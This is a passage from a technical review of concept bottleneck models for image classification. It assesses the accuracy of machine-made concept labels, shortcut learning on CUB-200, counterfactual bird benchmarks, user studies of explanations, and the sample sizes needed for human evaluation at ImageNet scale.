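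| Dataset and model | Labels from | Mean ROC-AUC | Worst tenth of concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, M-CBM | GPT-4.1 | 88.90% | 78.36% |
| ImageNet, M-CBM | InternVL3.5 | 70.97% | 59.28% |
| CUB-200, M-CBM | GPT-4.1 | 90.04% | 79.05% |
| CUB-200, M-CBM | InternVL3.5 | 74.49% | 58.14% |
| CUB-200, VLG-CBM checking every picture for every concept | Grounding DINO | 62.03% | 45.60% |

In every row, the training labels and the test labels come from the same model. If GPT-4.1 consistently mistook dry grass for stripes, a concept layer that detected dry grass would still score very well. De Santis and colleagues therefore say that a high ROC-AUC shows only that the labels are consistent and learnable. On CUB-200, M-CBM reached 90%, but in a separate check on that dataset's own attributes, GPT-4.1's labels agreed with human labels on only 69% of pairs.

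Low values are more informative. VLG-CBM's worst concepts fell below 50%, so for those concepts its concept layer had not learned even its training labels.

The choice of test pictures also affects the figure. M-CBM's test pictures, like its training pictures, activate a concept's autoencoder unit either strongly or not at all, which probably leaves out many of the harder pictures in between.

Even a ROC-AUC of 89% can mean many false alarms when a concept is rare. If 50 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures show a concept and the ROC-AUC over all of them is 88.9%, a picture with the concept ranks below about 5,500 pictures without it, on average.

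### What the labelling models get wrong

Some concepts, such as "warm to the touch" for skin lesions, have no correct label because a photograph can't show them. ImageNet models have such concepts too. The model in *Show and Tell* (Benou and Riklin Raviv, 2025) uses "the ability to change color" as evidence for a traffic light. CLIP scores every phrase, and this one presumably scores well on traffic lights because it is associated with them.

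Visible concepts can also fail to detect what their names say. In one of De Santis and colleagues' examples, VLG-CBM recognised a great grey shrike partly by "NOT large black spider", which contributed 0.88 to the class score. Hardly any bird photograph contains a large black spider, so the concept's score must have reflected something else.

Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, measured such errors against human labels. They gave each labelling model the human-written concept list, so a bad list could not be the cause. Precision is the share of "present" labels that are correct, and recall is the share of true cases that the model finds. The figures below are averages over all concepts:

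| Labelling model | Shapes3d (rendered objects, 42 concepts) | CelebA (faces, 39 concepts) | CUB-200 (112 concepts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 32% precision, 30% recall | 58%, 65% | 53%, 58% |
| Grounding DINO | 18%, 64% | 56%, 54% | 97%, 90% |
| LLaVA | 13%, 13% | 69%, 67% | 92%, 66% |

The poor results on Shapes3d probably come from its artificial pictures, since these models can surely recognise simple colours and shapes. The labels were mediocre on photographs of faces, which are closer to ImageNet.

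Grounding DINO's agreement with the human labels on CUB-200 looks suspiciously high. Because there were 112 concepts, those labels were probably the usual species-level ones. Annotators' labels for individual photographs match these only about 82% of the time, and a detector that processed each photograph separately should not match them more closely. VLG-CBM's class-specific checks could explain the result, because checking a photograph only for concepts listed for its class would give the detector most of the answer in advance.

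Debole and colleagues also trained models on these labels and compared class predictions with concept quality. On CUB-200, Label-free CBM recognised species almost as well as a CBM trained on human labels, with F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 0.68 and 0.69 respectively. But its concept ROC-AUC was 25%, compared with 91% for the other model. The absolute figures are doubtful, because 25% would mean that the scores usually rank pictures without a concept above pictures with it, which is hard to believe as an average over 112 concepts. The large gap between the two models is still a reason not to infer good concepts from good class predictions.

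### Recognising the wing from the head

A concept score can also be right for the wrong reason. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, using CUB-200, where most CBMs learn from species-level labels. They found that these labels match the labels for individual photographs on about 82% of picture-concept pairs. Counting only labels that the annotators were sure about raised this to just 84%.

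Concept accuracies of around 95% on CUB-200 are suspicious. A model that detected only what is visible in each photograph would match the species-level labels about 82% of the time. To score much higher, a model has to recognise the species and infer attributes that may not be visible.

Saralajew and colleagues also trained classifiers on the human labels for individual photographs, with no access to the pictures. The best one identified 37.5% of the birds, while common concept models exceed 70%. The researchers treat 37.5% as a rough reference rather than a ceiling, because the labels are noisy and a yes-or-no label omits detail that a picture contains.

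To find where the extra information comes from, they limited how much of the picture each feature could cover. A BagNet is a network whose features each depend on one small patch. They trained concept scores on top of several networks, froze the scores, and fitted a linear layer to predict the species from them:

| Area that each feature covers | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from the concept scores |
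|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the picture (ResNet50) | 95.8% | 72% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 43% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 16% |

With small patches, the concept scores carry about as much information about the species as the human labels do. Some of the information lost with small patches is legitimate, since a concept like body shape needs a wide view. Saralajew and colleagues also acknowledge that changing the network may change more than the patch size.

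Small patches make it possible to trace every score to a place in the picture. Saralajew and colleagues checked whether a concept's score peaked near the body part in its name, allowing a distance of 15% of the diagonal of the box around the bird. They counted only concepts that were present and that the model had detected:

| Body part in the concept's name | Trained on species-level labels | Trained on labels for each photograph |
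|---|---|---|
| Head | 80% near the right part | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |

With species-level labels, the model mostly used the head to detect concepts of the body, wings and tail. This makes sense because every photograph of a species has the same labels, and the head is a good guide to the species. Labelling each photograph separately made the model rely less on the head, but scores for tails and legs still peaked in the right place only 8% and 4% of the time.

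They then blurred the part that each concept names. In the model with 33-pixel patches, whose scores run from −1 to 1, this lowered the average score by 0.437, far more than blurring a random region did. Most of the drop came from head concepts, whose scores fell by 0.755, compared with 0.135 for concepts that name other parts.

The same test went worse for a concept embedding model (CEM), a variant of the CBM that represents each concept by a vector and shows the user a single score. Blurring lowered these scores, which run from 0 to 1, by an average of 0.034, only 0.017 more than blurring a random region did. Yet it changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases, so a user watching the concept scores would have seen almost no sign of why the prediction changed.

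Another problem comes from how a linear concept layer computes its scores. The score of concept i is

sᵢ = wᵢᵀa = ‖wᵢ‖ ‖a‖ cos θᵢ

where a is the feature vector, wᵢ holds the concept's weights and θᵢ is the angle between them. Only the angle shows how well the picture fits the concept. A longer feature vector makes every positive score larger, and in a standard CBM the pictures with longer vectors did have more concepts near their maximum (a correlation of 0.575). Removing the effect of length also removed most of the model's ability to classify. Species accuracy fell from 39.8% to 3.4%.

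### How much of this applies to ImageNet

Saralajew and colleagues limit their conclusions to CUB-200, and the exact figures won't transfer to ImageNet, but the causes are present there too. Most ImageNet CBMs put a linear concept layer on a frozen backbone whose features cover most of the image. ImageNet classes also differ in their typical surroundings, which gives the concept layer more shortcuts than it has on CUB-200.

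The labelling method probably has the most effect on whether a concept detects what its name says. The class-specific labels of VLG-CBM and the main version of the Multimodal CBM allow the same shortcut as species-level labels. M-CBM labels individual pictures from a range of classes, which should make the shortcut less effective. Label-free CBM also learns from a separate score for each picture, but CLIP computes that score from the whole picture. Saralajew and colleagues cite a study in which the concept scores of label-free CBMs kept 87% to 90% of their value after the researchers deleted the region showing the concept.

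### Changing one attribute at a time

*SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model detects a bird's attributes from the image or infers them from the species. A picture of a blue jay with a yellow crown, for example, would show which, but no such bird exists, so the paper uses generated pictures of birds with one attribute replaced.

Image generators tend to ignore such requests and draw an ordinary blue jay. FLUX, the generator in this study, starts from random noise and removes it in steps. Bader and colleagues generate two pictures from the same noise, one of a blue jay with a yellow crown and one of any bird with a yellow crown. At each step, they average the two noise predictions where the predictions are similar and leave them unchanged elsewhere. They reduce this averaging as the pictures develop, so the blue jay gains a yellow crown but otherwise stays a blue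 jay.

They tried 1,485 combinations of species and attribute, with 500 pictures of each. A vision-language model discarded failed pictures, and people checked samples of the rest. The final benchmark has 38,400 pictures covering 33 species, 32 new attributes and 768 combinations.

The CBMs had to say whether each attribute was present, and Bader and colleagues tested them on the 17 new attributes that CBMs usually learn. Models like CLIP instead had to choose one option from a group, such as all crown colours:

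| Model | Task | Reported the new attribute | Still reported the old one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CBM, independent training | yes or no | 40.8% | 48.4% |
| Original CBM, joint training | yes or no | 34.3% | 46.0% |
| Concept embedding model | yes or no | 45.7% | 12.8% |
| People | yes or no | 94.0% | 3.2% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | choose one | 45.5% | 26.8% |
| EVA-CLIP | choose one | 46.8% | 22.4% |
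| People | choose one | 92.4% | 2.7% |

Bader and colleagues emphasise that every CBM detected the new attribute less often than a coin flip would. This comparison is a little unfair, because most attributes are absent from most birds and a conservative model will often predict that an attribute is absent. More tellingly, the original CBM predicted the old attribute more often than the new one. On ordinary CUB-200 photographs, the same models were about 96% accurate on these attributes.

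CLIP did much better than the 9.3% expected from guessing, but it chose the missing attribute in more than a quarter of cases. These errors matter for ImageNet because Label-free CBM trains on CLIP's scores and LaBo uses them as its concept scores. The scores may be right for typical pictures but wrong for unusual ones, such as a zebra without stripes, where a user most needs an accurate explanation.

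Models may also make errors on generated pictures for reasons unrelated to the swap. Running the same models on generated birds with their normal attributes would show how large this effect is. A version for ImageNet seems feasible but would cover only some classes, because the image generator must be able to draw them reliably. Bader and colleagues chose their 33 species on this basis, using FLUX.

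### Location maps on ImageNet

SALF-CBM, Benou and Riklin Raviv's model, extends Label-free CBM with a map for each concept that shows where in the picture the concept scores highly. Its training relies on the fact that a region has more influence on CLIP's output when it is circled in red. Benou and Riklin Raviv make 49 versions of each training picture, each with a red circle at a different point of a 7 × 7 grid, and use CLIP to compare every version with every concept. For ImageNet, this means encoding about 63 million pictures.

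The concept layer learns to reproduce these scores at each grid point, using Label-free CBM's cubed cosine loss. The model then pools each map into one score and passes the scores to a sparse final layer. With 4,741 concepts on a ResNet50, it reaches 75.32% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 71.95% for Label-free CBM and 76.13% for the network without a concept layer.

People have outlined the main object in 4,276 ImageNet validation pictures, and Benou and Riklin Raviv tested their maps against these outlines. The maps classified 76.94% of pixels correctly as object or background. The overlap between map and object, divided by the total area the two cover together, averaged 58.30%. On these two measures, the best saliency tool they tested was FullGrad, with 73.04% and 55.78%.

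This test, however, used class names, such as "An image of a zebra", in place of the concepts. The result shows that the zebra map roughly locates the zebra, but not that a map for "striped" locates stripes. Testing that would require outlines of parts or labels for attributes in at least a few classes.

The maps also don't show which pixels produced a score. CLIP still processes the whole picture when there is a circle on it, and each position in a ResNet50's last layer depends on most of the picture. A high value on the zebra's body could therefore depend on the grass around it. Researchers could easily test this by using the existing outlines to blur everything outside the object and checking whether the score for "striped" falls.

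Benou and Riklin Raviv also asked 25 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how well the names of 20 of the model's concepts described the five pictures that scored highest on each. The average rating was 3.56, compared with below 3 for names given to the output units of an ordinary ResNet50. Half of the 20 concepts came from the 30% that an automatic measure rated most interpretable. Weighting the two groups by their true sizes lowers the average to about 3.4. Such ratings can also miss the zebra problem, because five pictures of zebras on grassland fit the name "striped".

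### How many human labels would be enough

A sample of human labels from all 1,000 ImageNet classes would settle much of this, and it could be fairly small. To estimate a share p with a margin of error e at 95% confidence, a random sample needs

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e²

labels. The worst case is p = 0.5. The number of labels depends on how detailed the answer has to be:

| What to estimate | Margin of error | Picture-concept pairs |
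|---|---|---|
| One accuracy for the whole model | ±2 points | 2,401 |
| One accuracy per class | ±10 points | 97,000 |
| One accuracy per class | ±5 points | 385,000 |
| One accuracy for each of M-CBM's 2,648 concepts | ±10 points | 257,000 |

People could check five concepts that the model often uses to explain each class, looking for each concept in 20 validation pictures of that class. This makes 100 concept-picture pairs per class and 100,000 in total. Drawing pairs completely at random would waste most of the effort on absent concepts. If about 25 of the 2,648 concepts apply to a typical picture, a model that marks every concept as absent is right on 99% of random pairs.

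This design would also reveal concepts that only detect the class. Some teapots are blue and others aren't, so a real detector of "blue" should score the blue teapots higher. A score that only reflects whether the image shows a teapot would have a ROC-AUC of about 50% among teapots.

The sample would give a precise overall figure but only a rough one for each class. If errors were independent, the margin of error would be just under 10 percentage points for each class's 100 pairs and about 0.3 points for the full sample. But a model that gets a concept wrong in one teapot will probably get it wrong in others. With a correlation of 0.1 between errors on the same concept, the margins would grow to about 17 points and 0.5 points.

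Three people should judge each pair, with the option to answer "can't tell", because labels from single annotators caused some of the problems on CUB-200. This would require 300,000 judgements, about 8% of the number collected for CUB-200. At five seconds per judgement, the work would take roughly 420 hours. Measuring how often the model misses a concept would require more labels, for concepts it rarely uses for a class.

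Human labels could also improve the concepts. *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026) combines a vision-language model's knowledge with a small set of human labels, using a Gaussian process, a statistical method that here estimates a picture's labels from those of similar pictures. Its concepts were more accurate than those of models trained only on machine-made labels, even when people had labelled just 1% of the data.

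Labelling even one per cent of ImageNet's training pictures, about 12,800, for all 2,648 concepts would take 34 million judgements, nine times as many as CUB-200 required. The method also supports active learning, which might reduce this number by having an algorithm select the pictures whose labels would help most.

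## Can people use explanations that cover a thousand classes?

A concept needs to be useful to readers as well as accurately named. People should be able to recognise it in a picture, use it to predict what the model will do, or use it to notice that a prediction is wrong. Researchers have tested usefulness much less than accuracy.

Sarkar and colleagues, whose ImageNet model has 100 unlabelled concepts, ran an early, very small test. They showed ten people five high-scoring pictures for each concept tested and asked them to choose the closest description from a list. For CIFAR-10, the list contained the class names and five properties, such as "pointy" and "gray". For ImageNet, it contained ten rough categories, such as "dog" and "watch", and ten more abstract entries, such as "circular" and "cat face". Agreement ranged from 90% to 100% for five CIFAR-10 concepts and from 50% to 100% for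 ten ImageNet concepts.

The text lists eleven percentages for the ten ImageNet concepts, so one must be an error. The eleven average 73%, and leaving out any one gives an average between 70% and 75%. That is far above the 5% expected from guessing among 20 options, but it's weak evidence that people can understand the model's concepts. The researchers tested only ten hand-picked concepts out of 100, and multiple choice makes the task easier, because someone who sees no common theme in five pictures can still rule out "cucumber". Some of the disagreement may also be trivial, since the options included both "wolf" and "wolf face".

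*Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025) describes a stricter test with 72 people. They had to pick the odd one out of five pictures, and to name a concept in one or two words of their own or write "no pattern".

### Concepts are clearest in extreme pictures

Showing people only the highest-scoring pictures can make a concept look clearer than it is. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested this with more than 1,900 crowdworkers and 767 randomly drawn units from nine networks. Each person saw nine pictures that strongly activated a unit and nine that barely activated it, then judged which of two new pictures activated it more.

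When the two new pictures were the most extreme in ImageNet, people were right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For two of the networks, the researchers repeated the test with slightly less extreme pictures, from the 99th percentile of activation. Accuracy dropped sharply, even though the example pictures were the same.

This is a problem for explanations because most pictures aren't extreme examples of any concept. A person may recognise "striped" in five zebras and still not know why a deckchair got a middling score for that concept.

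None of the nine models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, the oldest, although they ranged from 6.8 million to 89 million weights and some had learned from 400 million images instead of about one million. Better backbones have raised the accuracy of concept-based models, but this result suggests that their features won't become easier to interpret without further work. The units came from ordinary networks, however, so concepts trained to match a name could be easier to interpret.

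### Explanations make wrong predictions convincing

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested whether explanations help people tell correct predictions from wrong ones. Its 19 studies, each with 50 crowdworkers, covered four kinds of visual explanation. Grad-CAM heatmaps and those of BagNet, the small-patch network, were also tested on ImageNet.

In one task, people saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In the other, they saw explanations for four classes, without the class names, and had to pick the correct class:

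| Result on ImageNet | Grad-CAM | BagNet |
|---|---|---|
| Believed a correct prediction | 70.8% | 66.0% |
| Believed a wrong prediction | 55.2% | 64.4% |
| Picked the correct class when the model was right | 51.2% | 38.4% |
| Picked the correct class when the model was wrong | 30.0% | 26.0% |

Random guessing would score 25% in the last two rows, so the explanations were almost useless when the model had made a mistake, which is when people need them most. People still believed more than half of the wrong predictions.

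The method most similar to a CBM in these studies is ProtoPNet, which adds up weighted similarities between parts of the picture and patches from training images. In Kim and colleagues' test on CUB-200, people using it picked the correct species 54.5% of the time when the model was right. None of the four methods names its concepts, and a named concept such as "black crown" is probably easier to check than a similarity between two patches. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) also objects that the studies hid the similarity scores and asked for finer ratings than people can give reliably.

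Participants nevertheless wanted explanations. On average, they would switch to a model without explanations only if it was 6.2 points more accurate in low-risk uses, or 10.9 points in high-risk ones. Label-free CBM loses 4.2 points on ImageNet, which is less than either figure. The lost accuracy may therefore matter less to users than researchers assume, although people who would give up 6.2 points or more for explanations may be overestimating how much explanations help.

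### How many concepts a person can check

*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested weighted sums of named concepts, the form CBMs use. The 125 crowdworkers saw pictures of scenes, ticked the concepts they could find, and guessed which of four classes the model had predicted. The interface added up the class scores from the ticked concepts. A fourth group saw ten example pictures for each class instead.

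| Explanation | Concepts in the picture that people found | Median time per picture | Model's prediction guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example pictures | not applicable | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

The researchers used only pictures for which the correct concepts led to the model's prediction, so someone who ticked the right concepts every time would have scored 100%. The advantage over example pictures is at most 4.8 points. If the four groups were about equal in size, the standard error of that difference is roughly seven points, so the advantage could easily be due to chance.

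Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should have no more than 32 concepts, but their evidence for this limit is mixed. People found a smaller share of the concepts as the list grew, and only 6% preferred explanations with 64 concepts. However, people predicted the model's output about as well with 32 concepts as with eight. The limit probably reflects how long an explanation people will tolerate, and developers looking for a fault might accept longer ones than crowdworkers do.

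Models that use about five concepts per decision, as measured by NEC or NCC, are well within this limit, while LaBo's sums of 50,000 terms exceed it. But the study covered four classes at a time, so it didn't test most of what makes ImageNet hard.

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 use ImageNet pictures, but their tasks are mostly easier. In *Concepts from Representations* (2026), volunteers rated explanations from a new CBM and from LaBo on criteria such as whether the concepts were visible and clearly led to the prediction. They saw only pictures the models classified correctly, so the ratings can't show whether the explanations reveal the models' mistakes. People also can't tell from a list of plausible phrases whether those phrases caused the prediction.

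Two other studies have better controls. In *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026), people judged whether a picture showed a named concept. A control group judged random ImageNet pictures, which shows how often people say yes regardless of the picture. *ProDG* (2026) compares explanations built from the most strongly activated classes with ones built from random classes. On ImageNet, people chose the better match more often than chance, but each question covered only three pictures.

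### What grows with the number of classes

An explanation can stay at five concepts however many classes there are. To anticipate what the model will do with new pictures, though, a person has to know its whole vocabulary and how the classes share it. If a model has C classes, K concepts in total and n concepts per class, each concept serves an average of

s = Cn / K

classes. For ImageNet, this gives:

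| Model | Concepts in total | Concepts per class | Classes per concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| QPM | 50 | 5 | 100 |
| M-CBM | 2,648 | 5 | 1.9 |
| Label-free CBM | 4,505 | about 30 | about 7 |

With a thousand classes and five concepts per class, a designer can't have both a small vocabulary and concepts that belong to only a few classes. A reader could learn QPM's 50 features, but would need to know what each one looks like in 100 classes. M-CBM's concepts are more specific, but there are too many to learn. At 1.4 seconds per concept, the fastest pace in Ramaswamy and colleagues' study, checking one picture for all 2,648 of M-CBM's concepts would take about an hour. AnyBottle uses a few dozen concepts, but only on tasks with about ten classes.

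Explanations can also be hard to use when classes are nearly identical. ImageNet has separate classes for the Norfolk terrier and the Norwich terrier, which differ mainly in their ears. Someone who doesn't know this can't judge whether "short legs" is a good reason to choose one over the other.

User studies tend to replace exact class names with broad categories. Sarkar and colleagues offered "dog" as an option because their participants didn't know the exact class names. *MorphoSHAP* (2026) also used broad categories when it tested heatmaps with 43 people and 150 randomly drawn ImageNet classes. This is sensible for heatmaps, but replacing "Norfolk terrier" with "dog" removes the distinction that a concept explanation has to justify.

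### Trees of concepts

One remedy is to split the decision into steps, so that a reader compares a few groups at a time. *Coarse-to-Fine Concept Bottleneck Models* (Panousis, Ienco and Marcos, 2023) uses two levels of concepts. The upper level describes the whole picture, and each of its concepts determines which finer attributes the model checks for in separate patches. This keeps a fox's attributes out of explanations for cars. But the upper-level concepts can be class names such as "Arctic Fox", in which case the first step of the explanation only repeats the predicted class.

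In *Concept Flow Models*, Wang and Paschke (2026) arrange the classes themselves in a tree. They average CLIP's image vectors for each class, group classes with similar averages, and have a language model name the groups. Each branching point has its own short list of concepts, which the classifier uses to compute a probability for every branch. A class's probability is the product of the branch probabilities along its path, apart from a learned correction for each class.

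In one example, the classifier mixed up a parking meter and a reel. Its three steps had probabilities of 100%, 69.24% and 99.21%, so a reader could see that the second step was doubtful. The product was 68.69%, compared with about 99% for three correct predictions. The concepts were less helpful, as they included "tactical utility belt", which had little to do with the picture. Even a correctly classified picture of the weightlifting exercise "clean and jerk" activated "child-sized cleaning tool", perhaps because of the word "clean".

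Wang and Paschke ran their main experiments on datasets with 10 to 200 classes. They added one experiment on the full ImageNet, with 1,000 concepts and CLIP's ViT-B/32 as the backbone. For comparison, they replaced the concepts with random dictionary phrases:

| Model on ImageNet | Accuracy | Concepts per class (NEC) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 73.03% | none |
| LaBo | 72.86% | 868 |
| Flat CBM, random phrases | 72.82% | 854 |
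| Concept Flow Model | 72.88% | 339 |
| Concept Flow Model, random phrases | 69.61% | 260 |

In the flat models covering all 1,000 classes, random phrases work as well as real ones when each class has hundreds of concepts, which confirms what the smaller tests of leakage suggested. The choice of concepts matters more in the tree, but it still does only 3.3 points worse with random phrases.

The 339 concepts per class are ten times Ramaswamy and colleagues' limit for readers. The ImageNet tree also has only five branching points for 1,000 classes, so each one has about 200 branches on average. A balanced binary tree would need about ten steps, each with an easy choice. However, Wang and Paschke found that deeper trees were less accurate when the total number of concepts stayed the same, because each branching point then gets fewer of them. A sparsity penalty can shorten the explanations. On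 CIFAR-10, it reduced the tree to five concepts per class with 90.66% accuracy, compared with 85.85% for a flat CBM of the same length. The obvious next step is to try the penalty on ImageNet.

Wang and Paschke didn't test their trees on people, but Kim and colleagues' HIVE study tested ProtoTree, a decision tree of image patches for CUB-200. The full tree has 511 branching points and overwhelmed people in a pilot study, so the main study asked participants to make only the last two decisions. Participants reached the correct species 33.8% of the time, only slightly above the 25% expected from guessing.

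The tree format doesn't seem to have caused this, because participants scored 86.5% on questions about how a simple decision tree works. Their ratings of how similar two patches were barely correlated with the model's (0.06). Named concepts could therefore make trees much easier to follow, as long as the names are accurate.

### Scores that stand in for people

Testing every concept on people is expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that their method would cost about $25,000 for the roughly 7,000 units of GoogLeNet, with 30 responses per unit. At that rate, testing M-CBM's 2,648 concepts would cost about $10,000. A research group could afford that once, but not for every version of a model it wants to compare.

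An automatic score would solve this if it agreed with people, but some plausible scores don't. Kim and colleagues found that three measures of how well heatmaps locate an object had almost no correlation with participants' confidence in a prediction. SALF-CBM's ImageNet test of its concept maps also measured overlap with outlined objects, so it can show that a map is in the right place, but not that it helps anyone.

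Zimmermann and colleagues released the responses they collected so that others could build better scores. They also tested whether units are easier to read if they respond to one small region or to few pictures. Neither property predicted how well people did. Designers of sparse autoencoders hope that rarely active units will be readable, and the second result gives some reason to doubt this, though it comes from ordinary units.

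*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) proposes scores for how clear a concept's example pictures are, whether they show several unrelated things, how similar two concepts are, and how redundant a set of concepts is. User studies compared the first three scores with human perception. This is the right kind of check, but a score that works for one set of concepts also needs testing on models that weren't used to develop it.

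Human checks of automatic methods can also be very narrow. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), 21 people started on the same task as an automated system that names the units of a sparse autoencoder. The study covered only two units, for bare branches and bodies of water, and took people 25 minutes on average. Results on two easily named units can't show how well the system names thousands of others.

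Designers may also want to train models to score well on such a measure, as Zimmermann and colleagues suggest. The designers would then have to test the trained models with people again, because training could raise the score without making the concepts any clearer.

### A study with randomly drawn classes and concepts

A fairly cheap study could show whether people understand a concept-based model at ImageNet's scale. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a suitable measure, the utility of an explanation:

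P(correct prediction | with explanation) − P(correct prediction | no explanation)

Here, a correct prediction means that the person predicts what the model will do, even when the model is wrong.

Participants would see a picture and the model's four highest-scoring classes, often near-identical, and guess which one the model chose. The study would draw pictures at random from all 1,000 classes, with equal numbers of right and wrong predictions. M-CBM would be a good model to test because it uses about five concepts per class, so four classes need at most about 20 concepts, which is within the range that people accept. The study should show the concepts and their weights but hide the concept scores, since participants could otherwise add up the numbers without looking at the picture.

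One group would see the real explanations, a second would see none, and a control group would see explanations with random concepts. Random strings would be too weak a control, because nobody can look for "mancipatio" in a photograph and almost any real phrase would do better. Shuffling M-CBM's own concept names would be a stricter control, since the explanations would still look sensible. In a second task, people should match randomly drawn concepts to pictures with ordinary scores as well as extreme ones.

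The researchers should preregister the study, which means publishing the hypotheses, the rules for excluding participants and the analysis before they collect any data. To detect a difference of δ between two groups with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

people, where σ is the standard deviation between participants. It was about 25 points in Ramaswamy and colleagues' study, so detecting a ten-point difference would take 98 people per group, and a five-point difference 392. For three groups of 392, at 15 minutes each and the $12 an hour that both HIVE and Ramaswamy and colleagues paid, the wages would come to about $3,500.
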